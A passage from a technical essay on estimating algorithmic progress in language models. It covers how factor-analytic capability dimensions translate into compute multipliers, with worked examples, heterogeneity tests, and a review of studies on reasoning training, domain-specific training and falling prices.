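The general factor seems less sensitive to the sample than the smaller dimensions. DeepSeek V3 had the most influence of any model in Krakauer's five-benchmark table, and adding it turned the first component by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer sees this as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. But removing DeepSeek V3 from the full table turns the component by a similar 5.6 degrees, so the change may come from one unusual model rather than a new era of models. The change is also small, since two sets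 of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.994, where 1 means they are identical up to scale.

Language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have "jagged" abilities, meaning they are surprisingly good at some tasks and poor at others. The ADeLe Team also considers these two claims inconsistent, but they concern different comparisons. A model is jagged compared with people, whereas factors describe how models differ from one another. If every model were good at law and bad at visual puzzles, and better models were better at both, one factor could describe all the differences between them, even though each model would still be jagged by human standards.

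Zhou and colleagues instead define the abilities first, then rate how much of each a question demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding of other people's minds. Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 on every scale, where 5 also covers anything harder. From level 1 upwards, roughly a tenth as many people could answer correctly at each further level.

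OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its agreement with human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. Zhou and colleagues then measured how each model's success rate fell as the demand on a scale rose, and used that curve to estimate the model's ability on that scale.

In an example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this, whereas in the multidimensional logistic model described earlier, strength in one capability can compensate for weakness in another.

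The ratings also help predict results on new tasks. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand ratings and tested it on tasks left out of its training. Given one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the predictor assigned the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adding other models to the sample does not change a model's estimated abilities, which helps when comparing models from different years. But Zhou and colleagues chose the number of scales in advance, so their method can't show that language models have 18 separate abilities. If researchers estimated all 18 for many models, the estimates might correlate strongly, and a single factor might again explain most of the differences between models. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from only three developers, which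 is too few to find out.

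## How capability dimensions translate into compute multipliers

Factor analysis uses only scores, so turning capability dimensions into compute multipliers also takes an equation for how capability changes with training compute.

### One capability

Ho and colleagues assume that, within a model family, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k log F + b

Capability is modeled as C = k ln(F) + b, where C is the capability score and F is training compute. The slope k determines how much capability rises with compute, and the intercept b rises when methods improve. The estimate of k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units of capability.

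Suppose a better method raises the line by Δb. An old-method model matches a new one when

k log F_old + b = k log F_new + b + Δb

Subtracting b from both sides and dividing by k gives log(F_old/F_new) = Δb/k, and therefore

multiplier = F_old/F_new = exp(Δb/k)

Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by 0.168 gives 1.77, and exp(1.77) is 5.9, hence the estimate of a factor of about 6 a year.

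The slope is the weak point. Ho and colleagues had only three usable families, with four models in each:

| Family used for the slope | k | Δb per year (95% interval) | Multiplier per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20 (7 to 50) |

A smaller k raises the multiplier in two ways. First, the old method needs more compute to catch up, because a given increase in compute improves capability less. Second, growth in compute explains less of the past improvement, so better methods must explain more. Lowering k from 0.168 to 0.12 while keeping Δb at 0.297 would double the multiplier to 12, and the increase in Δb to 0.40 raises it further. At these values even rounding matters, since the rounded values in the last row give 28 instead of 20. Ho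 and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result than of the others, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

They also fitted one line to all the models with known training compute, regardless of family. This gave a k of 0.22 and a multiplier of only 2.7 a year. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gain this fit attributes to compute came from better methods.

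Ho and colleagues also estimated progress without the line, by looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The median reduction was about 10-fold a year, ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold across capability levels. Among models trained with similar amounts of compute, they found a median gain of about 0.4 capability units a year. The equation converts that gain into a compute reduction of exp(0.4/0.168), or about 11-fold, which is close to the 10-fold median. This agreement gives the equation some support, but both medians come from very few models, and Ho and colleagues trust them less than their main estimate.

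### Why the benchmark drops out

In the logistic score model, a benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a model's score depends on α(C − D). Two models get the same score when

α(C_old − D) = α(C_new − D)

Both α and D cancel, which leaves C_old = C_new. Two models that tie on one benchmark therefore tie on all of them, and the compute ratio between them is exp(Δb/k) whichever benchmark is used.

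The gain in percentage points can still differ greatly between benchmarks. Take two benchmarks with a slope of 4 and a model whose capability is 2. If the first benchmark has a difficulty of 2, a year of better methods (0.297 units) raises the model's score from 50% to 77%. If the second has a difficulty of 1, the same improvement raises its score from 98.2% to 99.4%. The multiplier is about 6 on both, because the old methods would have needed about six times as much compute to produce either gain.

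### Why the units drop out

The multiplier doesn't depend on the units of the capability scale either. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original scale and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one original unit equals roughly 24 points. On the index, k would be about 4.0 and Δb about 7.1, and their ratio would still be 1.77. Adding a constant to every model's capability doesn't change the multiplier, because Δb is the difference between two heights and the constant cancels out.

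Capability units have little meaning of their own. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the assumed S-shaped curve determines which gaps between models count as equal, and that other curves fit the scores just as well. On this view, nobody can tell whether going from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Compute is a count of operations, so it is meaningful to say that one model used twice as much as another. According to the essay, compute comparisons can show how much more efficient one model is than another, but a model trained ten times as efficiently is not necessarily ten times as capable.

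Changing the units of the capability scale doesn't affect the compute multiplier, but a nonlinear change leaves the multiplier the same only if an actual old-method model has the same capability as the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that old-method models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, and that a new-method model trained with 1 unit also has a capability of 3. The multiplier is 100. Squaring the scale changes the old models' capabilities to 1, 4 and 9 and the new model's to 9, so the new model still matches the old one trained with 100 units.

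Now suppose nobody trained the largest old model. On the first scale, a straight line through the two remaining models reaches 3 at 100 units, which is correct. On the squared scale, the line rises by 3 for each tenfold increase in compute and reaches 9 only at about 460 units. The formula exp(Δb/k) relies on such a line, so it needs a scale on which capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

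### Several capabilities

Ruan and colleagues wrote the same kind of equation for several capabilities at once. With F again standing for training compute, it is

S = θ log F + ν

Here S is a vector of a model's capabilities, such as its positions on the principal components. The compute slope θ is how far the model moves along each dimension when log F rises by 1 and the method stays the same. The vector ν contains the intercepts, and Δν is the shift at fixed compute from a better method.

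The equation fitted well within families. The first component rose linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9), and the smaller components generally did too. However, most families contain only a handful of models, which makes a high R² easier to get.

A benchmark with loadings γ measures the weighted sum γ·S = γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + .... Ruan and colleagues use such sums to express each model's performance as an amount of compute. They fit a line relating the performance of a reference family, Llama 2, on a task to log compute, then find the compute at which that line reaches another model's performance. Dividing this compute by the amount the other model actually used gives that model's multiplier relative to Llama 2 on the task.

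They use this conversion to put models from different families on one axis, and do not compare multipliers between benchmarks. The formula for that comparison is not in their paper, but it follows from their equations. On a benchmark with loadings γ, an old-method model ties with a new one when

γ·(θ log F_old + ν_old) = γ·(θ log F_new + ν_new)

Rearranging as before gives

multiplier = exp(γ·Δν / γ·θ)

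The fraction divides the benchmark improvement from using the better method at the same compute by the improvement from raising log compute by 1. With one dimension, γ is a single number that appears in both improvements and cancels, but with several dimensions it is a list and generally does not cancel.

If the shift is a multiple of the compute slope, Δν = cθ, the fraction equals c whatever the loadings are, so the multiplier is the same on every benchmark. Better methods then change the capabilities in the same proportions as extra compute would. If the shift points in any other direction, the multiplier differs between benchmarks with different loadings.

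The derivation assumes that the old and new methods have the same compute slope. Ruan and colleagues let each model family have its own slope. When the slopes differ, the multiplier changes with the amount of compute, which is why *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function of compute.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose models differ on a general dimension and on a contrast between mathematics and knowledge. When log compute rises by 1, a model gains 0.2 on the general dimension and nothing on the contrast, so θ = (0.2, 0). A year of better methods adds 0.3 to the general dimension and 0.1 to the contrast, so Δν = (0.3, 0.1).

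| Benchmark | Loadings (general, contrast) | Gain from a year of better methods | Gain when log compute rises by 1 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1, 1 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.2 | exp(2) = 7.4 |
| Mixed | 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | exp(1.5) = 4.5 |
| Knowledge | 1, −1 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 | exp(1) = 2.7 |

The mathematics gain is twice the knowledge gain. Because of the exponential, doubling a gain squares the multiplier, which is how 2.7 becomes 7.4.

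A dimension can have this effect even if it accounts for very little of the variance. Suppose the models in a table have a standard deviation of 1 on the general dimension and 0.2 on the contrast, and the two are uncorrelated. Their variances are 1 and 0.04, so the contrast accounts for 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%, of the total. Without measurement error, scores on the mathematics and knowledge benchmarks would correlate at 0.92. A researcher could reasonably discard the contrast as too small to matter, and would then assign a multiplier of 4.5 to all three benchmarks.

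The share of variance depends on how widely the models in the table differ, while the multiplier depends on how a year's shift compares with the compute slope. If the models were half as spread out on the general dimension, the contrast would account for 14% of the variance instead of 3.8%, but the three multipliers would not change.

Conversely, a dimension that explains much of the variance adds nothing to the dispersion if the ratio of gains from better methods to gains from extra compute is the same for that dimension as for the others.

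A specialised method can have a multiplier below 1 on some benchmarks. In the same example, a shift of (0.05, 0.15) gives a multiplier of 2.7 on mathematics and 0.6 on knowledge, so the old method would need less compute than the new one to reach the same knowledge score. StarCoder 15.5B, which was trained on code, may be a real case.

Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so an improvement confined to that stage has a multiplier of 1 on loss, however much it raises mathematics or coding scores. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 6-fold a year on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. Reinforcement learning may account for some of the gap, but GPT-2 was also very small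 by current standards, and the two estimates cover different periods.

### Uneven gains and unequal multipliers

A skill with a larger gain does not always have a larger multiplier. It did in the worked example only because compute improved mathematics and knowledge equally. Suppose instead that compute improves mathematics more than knowledge, with θ = (0.2, 0.05). The mathematics benchmark then gains 0.25 when log compute rises by 1, and the knowledge benchmark gains 0.15.

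| Shift at fixed compute | Mathematics gain | Knowledge gain | Mathematics multiplier | Knowledge multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.075) | 0.375 | 0.225 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

In the first row, mathematics improves much more than knowledge, but the multipliers are equal. In the second row, both skills improve by the same amount, but knowledge has the higher multiplier because the old method would need much more compute to match the gain in knowledge.

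The same distinction matters for a model that Cunningham and colleagues use to study whether AI could accelerate its own development. They separate a "narrow" capability, which helps improve algorithms, from a "broad" one, which produces economic value. Each has its own elasticity, the percentage by which it rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. They suggest that the narrow capability might grow much faster than the broad one if, for example, a shortage of data held the broad one back.

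Two capabilities can have different elasticities and still have the same compute multiplier. If better algorithms work exactly like extra compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect on each capability as doubling compute, so the multiplier is 2 for both, even if the narrow capability rises steeply and the broad one hardly moves. For small changes, the multipliers differ only if the ratio of efficiency elasticity to compute elasticity differs between the two capabilities.

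Cunningham and colleagues leave compute out of this part of their model for simplicity, so their model allows equal or unequal multipliers. But they define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. With two capabilities, this definition gives a single number for progress only if both have the same multiplier.

### Choosing different axes

Mathematics and knowledge can also serve as the axes in the worked example, in place of the general dimension and the contrast. The mathematics score is the general score plus the contrast, and the knowledge score is the general score minus the contrast. The compute slope (0.2, 0) then becomes (0.2, 0.2), and the shift (0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.2).

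| Benchmark | Loadings (mathematics, knowledge) | Gain from better methods | Gain when log compute rises by 1 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| Mixed | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Knowledge | 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

The multipliers are the same with either pair of axes. With the first pair, better methods improved general capability and also tilted models towards mathematics, which with the second pair becomes improving mathematics twice as much as knowledge. The second pair also doesn't show the small dimension separately, because mathematics and knowledge each have a variance of 1.04 and correlate at 0.92.

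Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sloth* that, under standard conditions, two sets of loadings and skills that predict the same scores for every model differ only in their choice of axes. This choice doesn't affect the multiplier, which depends only on how much each benchmark improves with better methods and with compute.

The multipliers depend on the predicted scores, so dropping a dimension changes them, but calling a factor "mathematics" instead of "reasoning" does not.

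### Separate efficiencies for separate skills

The Sloth model itself comes close to estimating the quantities in the formula. Maia Polo and colleagues designed it to predict how a large model will perform from the scores of smaller models in its family. Benchmark scores depend on a few skills, and each skill follows

skill = a + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t is the number of tokens, the pieces of text on which the model trained. Every family has its own value of a for each skill, while all families share the β values. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret a as the family's efficiency at turning compute into that skill. It also absorbs everything else that distinguishes the family, such as the quality of its data and any later training.

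For each skill, the difference between two families' values of a is the shift at fixed compute, and the β values determine how much the skill changes with compute. One could therefore use Sloth to calculate a compute multiplier for each skill, but Maia Polo and colleagues used it for prediction and did not calculate any.

They tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families, including LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2. In the main test, they gave Sloth data on only the smallest model in a family and had it predict the larger models' scores. Its errors were similar to or smaller than those of a version that gave every benchmark its own efficiencies and slopes. With three skills and 30 families, that version needs more than twice as many parameters. A few skills are therefore enough to predict scores on these benchmarks about as well as modeling each one separately.

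Shared slopes also worked well enough for prediction, but this doesn't show that families have the same slope. Ho and colleagues estimated slopes ranging from 0.12 to 0.20 across just three families, all from one developer.

The version with three skills predicted best on the families tested on all 12 benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues named the skills after the benchmarks with high loadings:

| Skill | Benchmarks with high loadings | Effect of size and training text | Effect of instruction tuning |
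|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH, GPQA, MMLU and others | Mostly size, with little effect of more text | Up in some families, down in others |
| Knowledge | ARC (school science), HellaSwag, WinoGrande | Strong effects of both | No clear effect |
| Instruction following | IFEval (following checkable instructions) | Some effect of both | Large improvement |

Knowledge responded most to size and training text, and seemed to depend least on the model family. In the formula, it has a large compute slope and small shifts between families, both of which lower the multiplier. If the same pattern holds for improvements over time, better methods should have a lower multiplier on knowledge than on reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the families differ in many ways besides the date of their methods.

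The skill definitions are also less stable than they appear in the table. With two skills instead of three, instruction following merged with the others, and with four, that skill could no longer be interpreted as instruction following.

According to Sloth, the best way to divide training compute between model size and training data depends on the skill, which a single figure for compute does not capture. Training compute is approximately 6 × s × t, where s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens, so a developer can use the same amount on a larger model or on more text. With 5.8 × 10²¹ operations, the best choice for reasoning is a model with 5.4 billion parameters trained on 0.18 trillion tokens. For knowledge, it is a model with only 0.16 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens. Maia Polo and colleagues limited the search to the range of sizes and token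 counts in their data, and both solutions lie at the edge of that range. They indicate whether each skill benefits more from parameters or from data, but they are not realistic designs.

A skill's compute slope therefore depends on how a developer uses the extra compute. If a developer switches from large models trained on little text to smaller models trained on more, with the same total compute, Sloth predicts that knowledge will improve and reasoning will decline. Someone who looked only at total compute would measure a multiplier above 1 on knowledge benchmarks and below 1 on reasoning benchmarks, even if the algorithms and data quality had not changed.

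### Skills that compute barely moves

The formula breaks down when extra compute has almost no effect on a skill, because the bottom of the fraction is then close to zero. Suppose a better method improves a benchmark by 0.1:

| Gain when log compute rises by 1 | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 28 |
| 0.02 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0 | None |

Every row has the same improvement, a third of the general gain in the worked example. A tiny error in the compute slope can change the multiplier almost a thousandfold. If the slope is zero, no amount of compute would let the old method catch up, so there is no multiplier. If extra compute makes the skill worse, the old method would catch up by using less compute, so the formula gives a multiplier below 1 even though the new method is better.

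Instruction following is the clearest example in Sloth. Instruction tuning changed this skill much more than differences in model size and training text did. A base model might need far more compute than any model in the data to match an instruction-tuned one, so estimating a multiplier would require extrapolating well beyond the evidence. A multiplier would also be a strange way to describe the improvement, since nobody would try to achieve it by training a larger base model.

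For a skill like this, reporting the shift itself, for example in standard deviations, is more informative. However, the result then depends on how much the models in the sample differ. If a method improves instruction following by one standard deviation in one table of models, the same improvement will be only half a standard deviation in a table where the models differ twice as much.

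## How to tell real differences between multipliers from error

Measurement error and a real difference between skills can both produce a multiplier of 10 on one benchmark and 3 on another. With more than two benchmarks, the two causes produce different patterns. If error is the only cause, the multipliers scatter around one value, regardless of what each benchmark tests. If better methods improve one skill more than extra compute would, and another skill less, the multipliers will be similar among benchmarks of the same skill and differ between skills. The same grouping should reappear with new models and new benchmarks.

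Two other causes can produce a pattern that resembles a difference between skills:

| Cause of the dispersion | Benchmarks of the same skill | Benchmarks of different skills | New models and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Differ as much as any others | No consistent difference | Different benchmarks have high multipliers |
| A second dimension | Similar multipliers | Different multipliers | The same skills have high multipliers |
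| Gains that grow with scale | Differ if some are harder | Similar if equally hard | Harder benchmarks have higher multipliers |
| One developer's priorities | Similar multipliers | Different multipliers | The pattern changes with the developer |

Contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training, and scores close to 0% or 100% can also create false dispersion.

### A test with six benchmarks

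Suppose a researcher has estimated a year's multiplier on three mathematics and three knowledge benchmarks. Natural logarithms are easier to work with, because errors in compute estimates multiply.

| Benchmark | Log-multiplier | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics 2 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Mathematics 3 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Knowledge 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge 2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
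| Knowledge 3 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Each log-multiplier has a standard error of 0.4, so the 95% interval for a multiplier of 10 runs from about 4.6 to 22. The heterogeneity statistic Q, which the statistician William Cochran introduced, compares the spread of the estimates with the spread that error would cause:

Q = Σ(x − average)² / (standard error)²

If the true multipliers are all equal, Q on average equals its degrees of freedom, the number of estimates minus the number of averages calculated from them. Here the overall average is 1.65, and the squared differences from it add up to 2.635. Dividing this sum by 0.16 gives a Q of about 16.5 on 5 degrees of freedom. Error alone would produce a value this high only about 0.6% of the time.

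The researcher then gives each skill its own average, 2.3 for mathematics and 1.0 for knowledge. The squared differences now add up to only 0.1, so Q is 0.6 on 4 degrees of freedom. The remaining differences are no more than error would explain, so two multipliers, 10 for mathematics and 2.7 for knowledge, are enough.

The result depends on the size of the standard error. If this were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the overall Q would be 4.1 on 5 degrees of freedom, and one multiplier would fit all six benchmarks.

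The researcher also has to choose the groups before looking at the multipliers. Six benchmarks can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and one of those splits will always separate the three highest multipliers from the three lowest. Even if the multipliers were unrelated to skill, the three mathematics benchmarks would have a one in ten chance of having either the three highest or the three lowest. With four benchmarks per skill, the chance of such a split falls to one in 35.

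### Errors that benchmarks share

The test assumes that the benchmarks' errors are independent. They rarely are, because the multipliers usually come from the same models and compute estimates.

If all six multipliers come from one pair of models, an error in either model's compute changes them all by the same factor. For example, overestimating the new model's compute by a factor of two halves every multiplier. Such an error adds no dispersion, so if the standard error of 0.4 includes this uncertainty, Q will be too small and the test could miss a real difference. When 80% of the error variance is common to all the benchmarks, the expected Q for equal multipliers is 1 instead of 5. The Q of 0.6 within the groups may be a sign of shared error, since independent errors would give a value that low only about 4% of the time.

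If the mathematics multipliers come from one pair of models and the knowledge multipliers from another, an error in one model's compute shifts every multiplier in its group, which looks like a difference between skills. The gap of 1.3 between the two averages is four times its standard error if the errors are independent, but only 2.5 times if 80% of the error variance is shared within each group.

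An error in the compute slope can exaggerate the differences between multipliers. If a researcher takes the slopes for all six benchmarks from one model family, and those slopes are half their true values, every log-multiplier doubles. Log-multipliers of 2.3 and 1.0 become 4.6 and 2.0, so the multipliers rise from 10 and 2.7 to 99 and 7.4. This error cannot make equal multipliers unequal, but it can make a modest gap look much larger. The ratio of the two log-multipliers stays at 2.3, so it is more reliable than either multiplier.

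If a researcher uses only one new model and its developer concentrated on mathematics, all the mathematics benchmarks will give similar multipliers, and adding more of them won't show that the model is unusual. It is better to count each pair of models as one observation. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the average log-multiplier for knowledge from the average for mathematics, which also cancels any error in that pair's compute. If pairs from four developers gave differences of 1.3, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.1, the average would be 1.25 with a standard error of 0.13, which would be much stronger evidence than six benchmarks and one pair.

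### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, as the Transformer does compared with the LSTM. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easier target for pretraining loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Pretraining loss is a single measure, so this difference can't come from a second skill.

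The same effect can make benchmarks of different difficulty give different multipliers. Suppose there is only one capability, and both methods reach a capability of 0 with 1 unit of compute. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 unit of capability with the old method and 1.25 with the new one.

| Capability required | Compute with the new method | Compute with the old method | Multiplier |
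|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |

If a score of 50% requires a capability of 2.5 on a knowledge benchmark and 5 on a mathematics benchmark, the multipliers for reaching 50% are 3.2 and 10. A researcher could easily mistake this gap for a difference between knowledge and mathematics.

Using the same new model for both benchmarks can rule this out. A new-method model trained with 10,000 units has the same capability as an old-method model trained with 100,000, so they tie on both benchmarks and the multiplier is 10 on both. If the multipliers for that new model still differ, growth with scale is not the reason. This can be difficult because a model good enough for the mathematics benchmark may score close to 100% on the knowledge one.

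Another way is to include both easy and hard benchmarks for each skill. If there is only one capability, the multiplier will depend on difficulty in the same way for every skill. If there is a second capability, mathematics and knowledge benchmarks of equal difficulty will have different multipliers.

It is uncertain how many methods behave like this. In the same experiments, a modern Transformer and one without several later improvements gained from compute at almost the same rate, so those improvements saved a similar share of compute at every scale. The largest Transformers had only 29 million parameters. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM, but making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer scaling rates a quarter smaller or larger changes this to 485-fold or about 36,000-fold.

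Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, also save more at larger scale. It cites two estimates, a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations and a 20-fold saving at 10^20. Both studies found that the saving grew with compute, but they disagree about its size. Nobody has measured how the saving from reasoning training changes with scale. Forethought expects it to grow, because reinforcement learning only works if the model already succeeds some of the time. Other savings may shrink, and Forethought cites evidence that filtering the training data helps less as compute rises.

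Growth with scale also can't explain all recent progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily. Developers can aim data at particular tasks, so better data is more likely to improve some skills more than others.

If growth with scale were the main cause of dispersion, multipliers should rise fairly smoothly with capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from December 2025, estimated how fast the compute needed for different scores on Artificial Analysis' general index was falling:

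| Score on the index | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2-fold |

The rates jump up and down, which looks more like error than real differences. The 2-fold rate comes from only two models released about a month apart. For a score of 10, leaving out one model could change the rate from 70-fold to almost nothing or to 10 million-fold, depending on which model is left out. These rates all come from one index, so a similar range across several benchmarks would not by itself be evidence that the benchmarks measure several skills.

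### Reasoning models and specialised training

Ho and Berg's article on reasoning models for Epoch AI gives some of the few published multipliers for the same models on different benchmarks. Early reasoning models had multipliers of around 10 on GPQA Diamond, which tests science, and on MATH and Mock AIME, which test mathematics. Individual estimates were between 1 and 100, so these results do not clearly show a difference between the two subjects.

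Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multipliers on Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond differ by a factor of four, or 1.4 in natural log. If the range from 1 to 100 were a 95% interval, each log-multiplier would have a standard error of about 1.2, and the difference between two independent ones would have a standard error of 1.7, which is larger than the gap. But both multipliers come from the same models, so some of the error cancels, and growth with scale can't explain the gap.

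Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks with scores for both. Most of the rest improved by more than 5 percentage points. GeoBench and a creative writing benchmark barely improved. But reasoning models did better on VPCT, which also uses images, so images alone don't explain the weak result on GeoBench. Ho and Berg warn that reasoning helps most on tasks with easily checked answers, and that most benchmarks consist of such tasks. The share of real tasks with no improvement could therefore be higher than 10%.

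These wider results are in percentage points, so they show that some benchmarks gained little but not how much their multipliers differ. About half of Claude's gain came from thinking longer when answering, so some of the spread may reflect how much extra thinking helps on each benchmark, which is not a saving in training compute.

Experiments that train a model on one subject give clearer evidence of differences between skills. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 percentage points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on benchmarks covering law, medicine, finance and fact-checking.

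The 18 models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from one area (mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects). Mathematics training improved mathematics and code scores but lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tasks. They repeated the mathematics training twice, once with a different starting model and once with a different learning algorithm. In all three versions, mathematics gained about 5 points more than the other subjects, a consistency that random error would not produce.

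The knowledge results are less convincing. Training on knowledge-intensive tasks also helped mathematics more than it helped other knowledge-intensive tasks. One finance model's score on PubMedQA, where the answers are yes, no or maybe, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the right format. Some apparent losses of knowledge may have the same cause.

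Experiments also disagree about whether mathematics and coding improve together. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on code made mathematics worse, and that training on logic puzzles improved mathematics but made coding worse. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that training on either mathematics or code improved both. The gains depended more on a problem's difficulty than on its subject, and were largest on problems the model could already solve fairly often. This is evidence that difficulty affects gains, but with smaller gains on harder problems.

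Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, came closer to measuring a shift at fixed compute. They trained models from scratch with and without standalone program code in the training data. They replaced the removed code with an equal amount of more of the other text, so the two models used about the same compute. Including code improved programming but lowered mathematics scores by 14% on average. This shows, without any estimate of compute, that adding code had a multiplier above 1 for programming and below 1 for much of mathematics.

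However, the effect of including code varied across mathematics benchmarks. It raised GSM8K scores by 0.4% but lowered MATH scores by 23% and Minerva-Math scores by 72%. These percentages are probably relative to the other model's score, which exaggerates changes from a low starting point. Even so, a test like the one above would probably show too much variation within mathematics for a single multiplier.

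The effect also varied among programming benchmarks. Including mathematical text in the training data raised scores by 37% on Codeforces, a set of competition problems, but lowered them by 17% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does. Zhao and colleagues found the same general pattern in models of other sizes and designs, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual training run. Real differences between multipliers may therefore not match the way researchers group benchmarks by subject.

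### Falling prices

Prices offer another comparison between skills. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the price of each token by the number of tokens a model used on the benchmark. Their main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score:

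| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models (90% interval) | Yearly fall, open-weight models (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models |

The price of mathematics appears to have fallen twice as fast as the price of science questions or software engineering, but the heterogeneity test gives little evidence that this difference is real. On a log scale, the three estimates have standard errors of about 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2. Weighting the estimates by precision gives a Q of 1.5 on 2 degrees of freedom, and error alone would produce a larger Q almost half the time. A single 7.5-fold yearly fall fits all three benchmarks. The test is only approximate because the estimates share many models and prices.

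Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, prices fell at almost the same rate for science and mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues regard these models as a better guide to technical progress, because competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. Across all models, prices fell faster for mathematics than for science, and this difference could therefore come partly from companies cutting their profit margins.

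Prices fell at rates that differed much more between score levels than between subjects. On GPQA Diamond alone, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. A hard mathematics benchmark and an easy knowledge benchmark could therefore show different rates even if subject had no effect.

Even a clear difference in prices would not establish a difference in training compute. The price of using a model depends on its size, the length of its answers, the hardware and the seller's margin. If a developer halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as much text, the training compute doubles, because it is proportional to parameters times tokens, but each token of an answer costs about half as much to produce. If the smaller model scores as well as the larger one, the price of reaching that score has fallen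 while the training compute has risen.

Some of these influences matter less when comparing benchmarks. For example, cheaper hardware lowers the price on every benchmark by the same factor. But a model may generate much more reasoning text on mathematics problems than on science questions, so answer length can create differences between benchmarks that training did not cause.

### Differences among 809 models

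Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated training efficiency directly, using 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main analysis uses only MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They repeated it with 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH.

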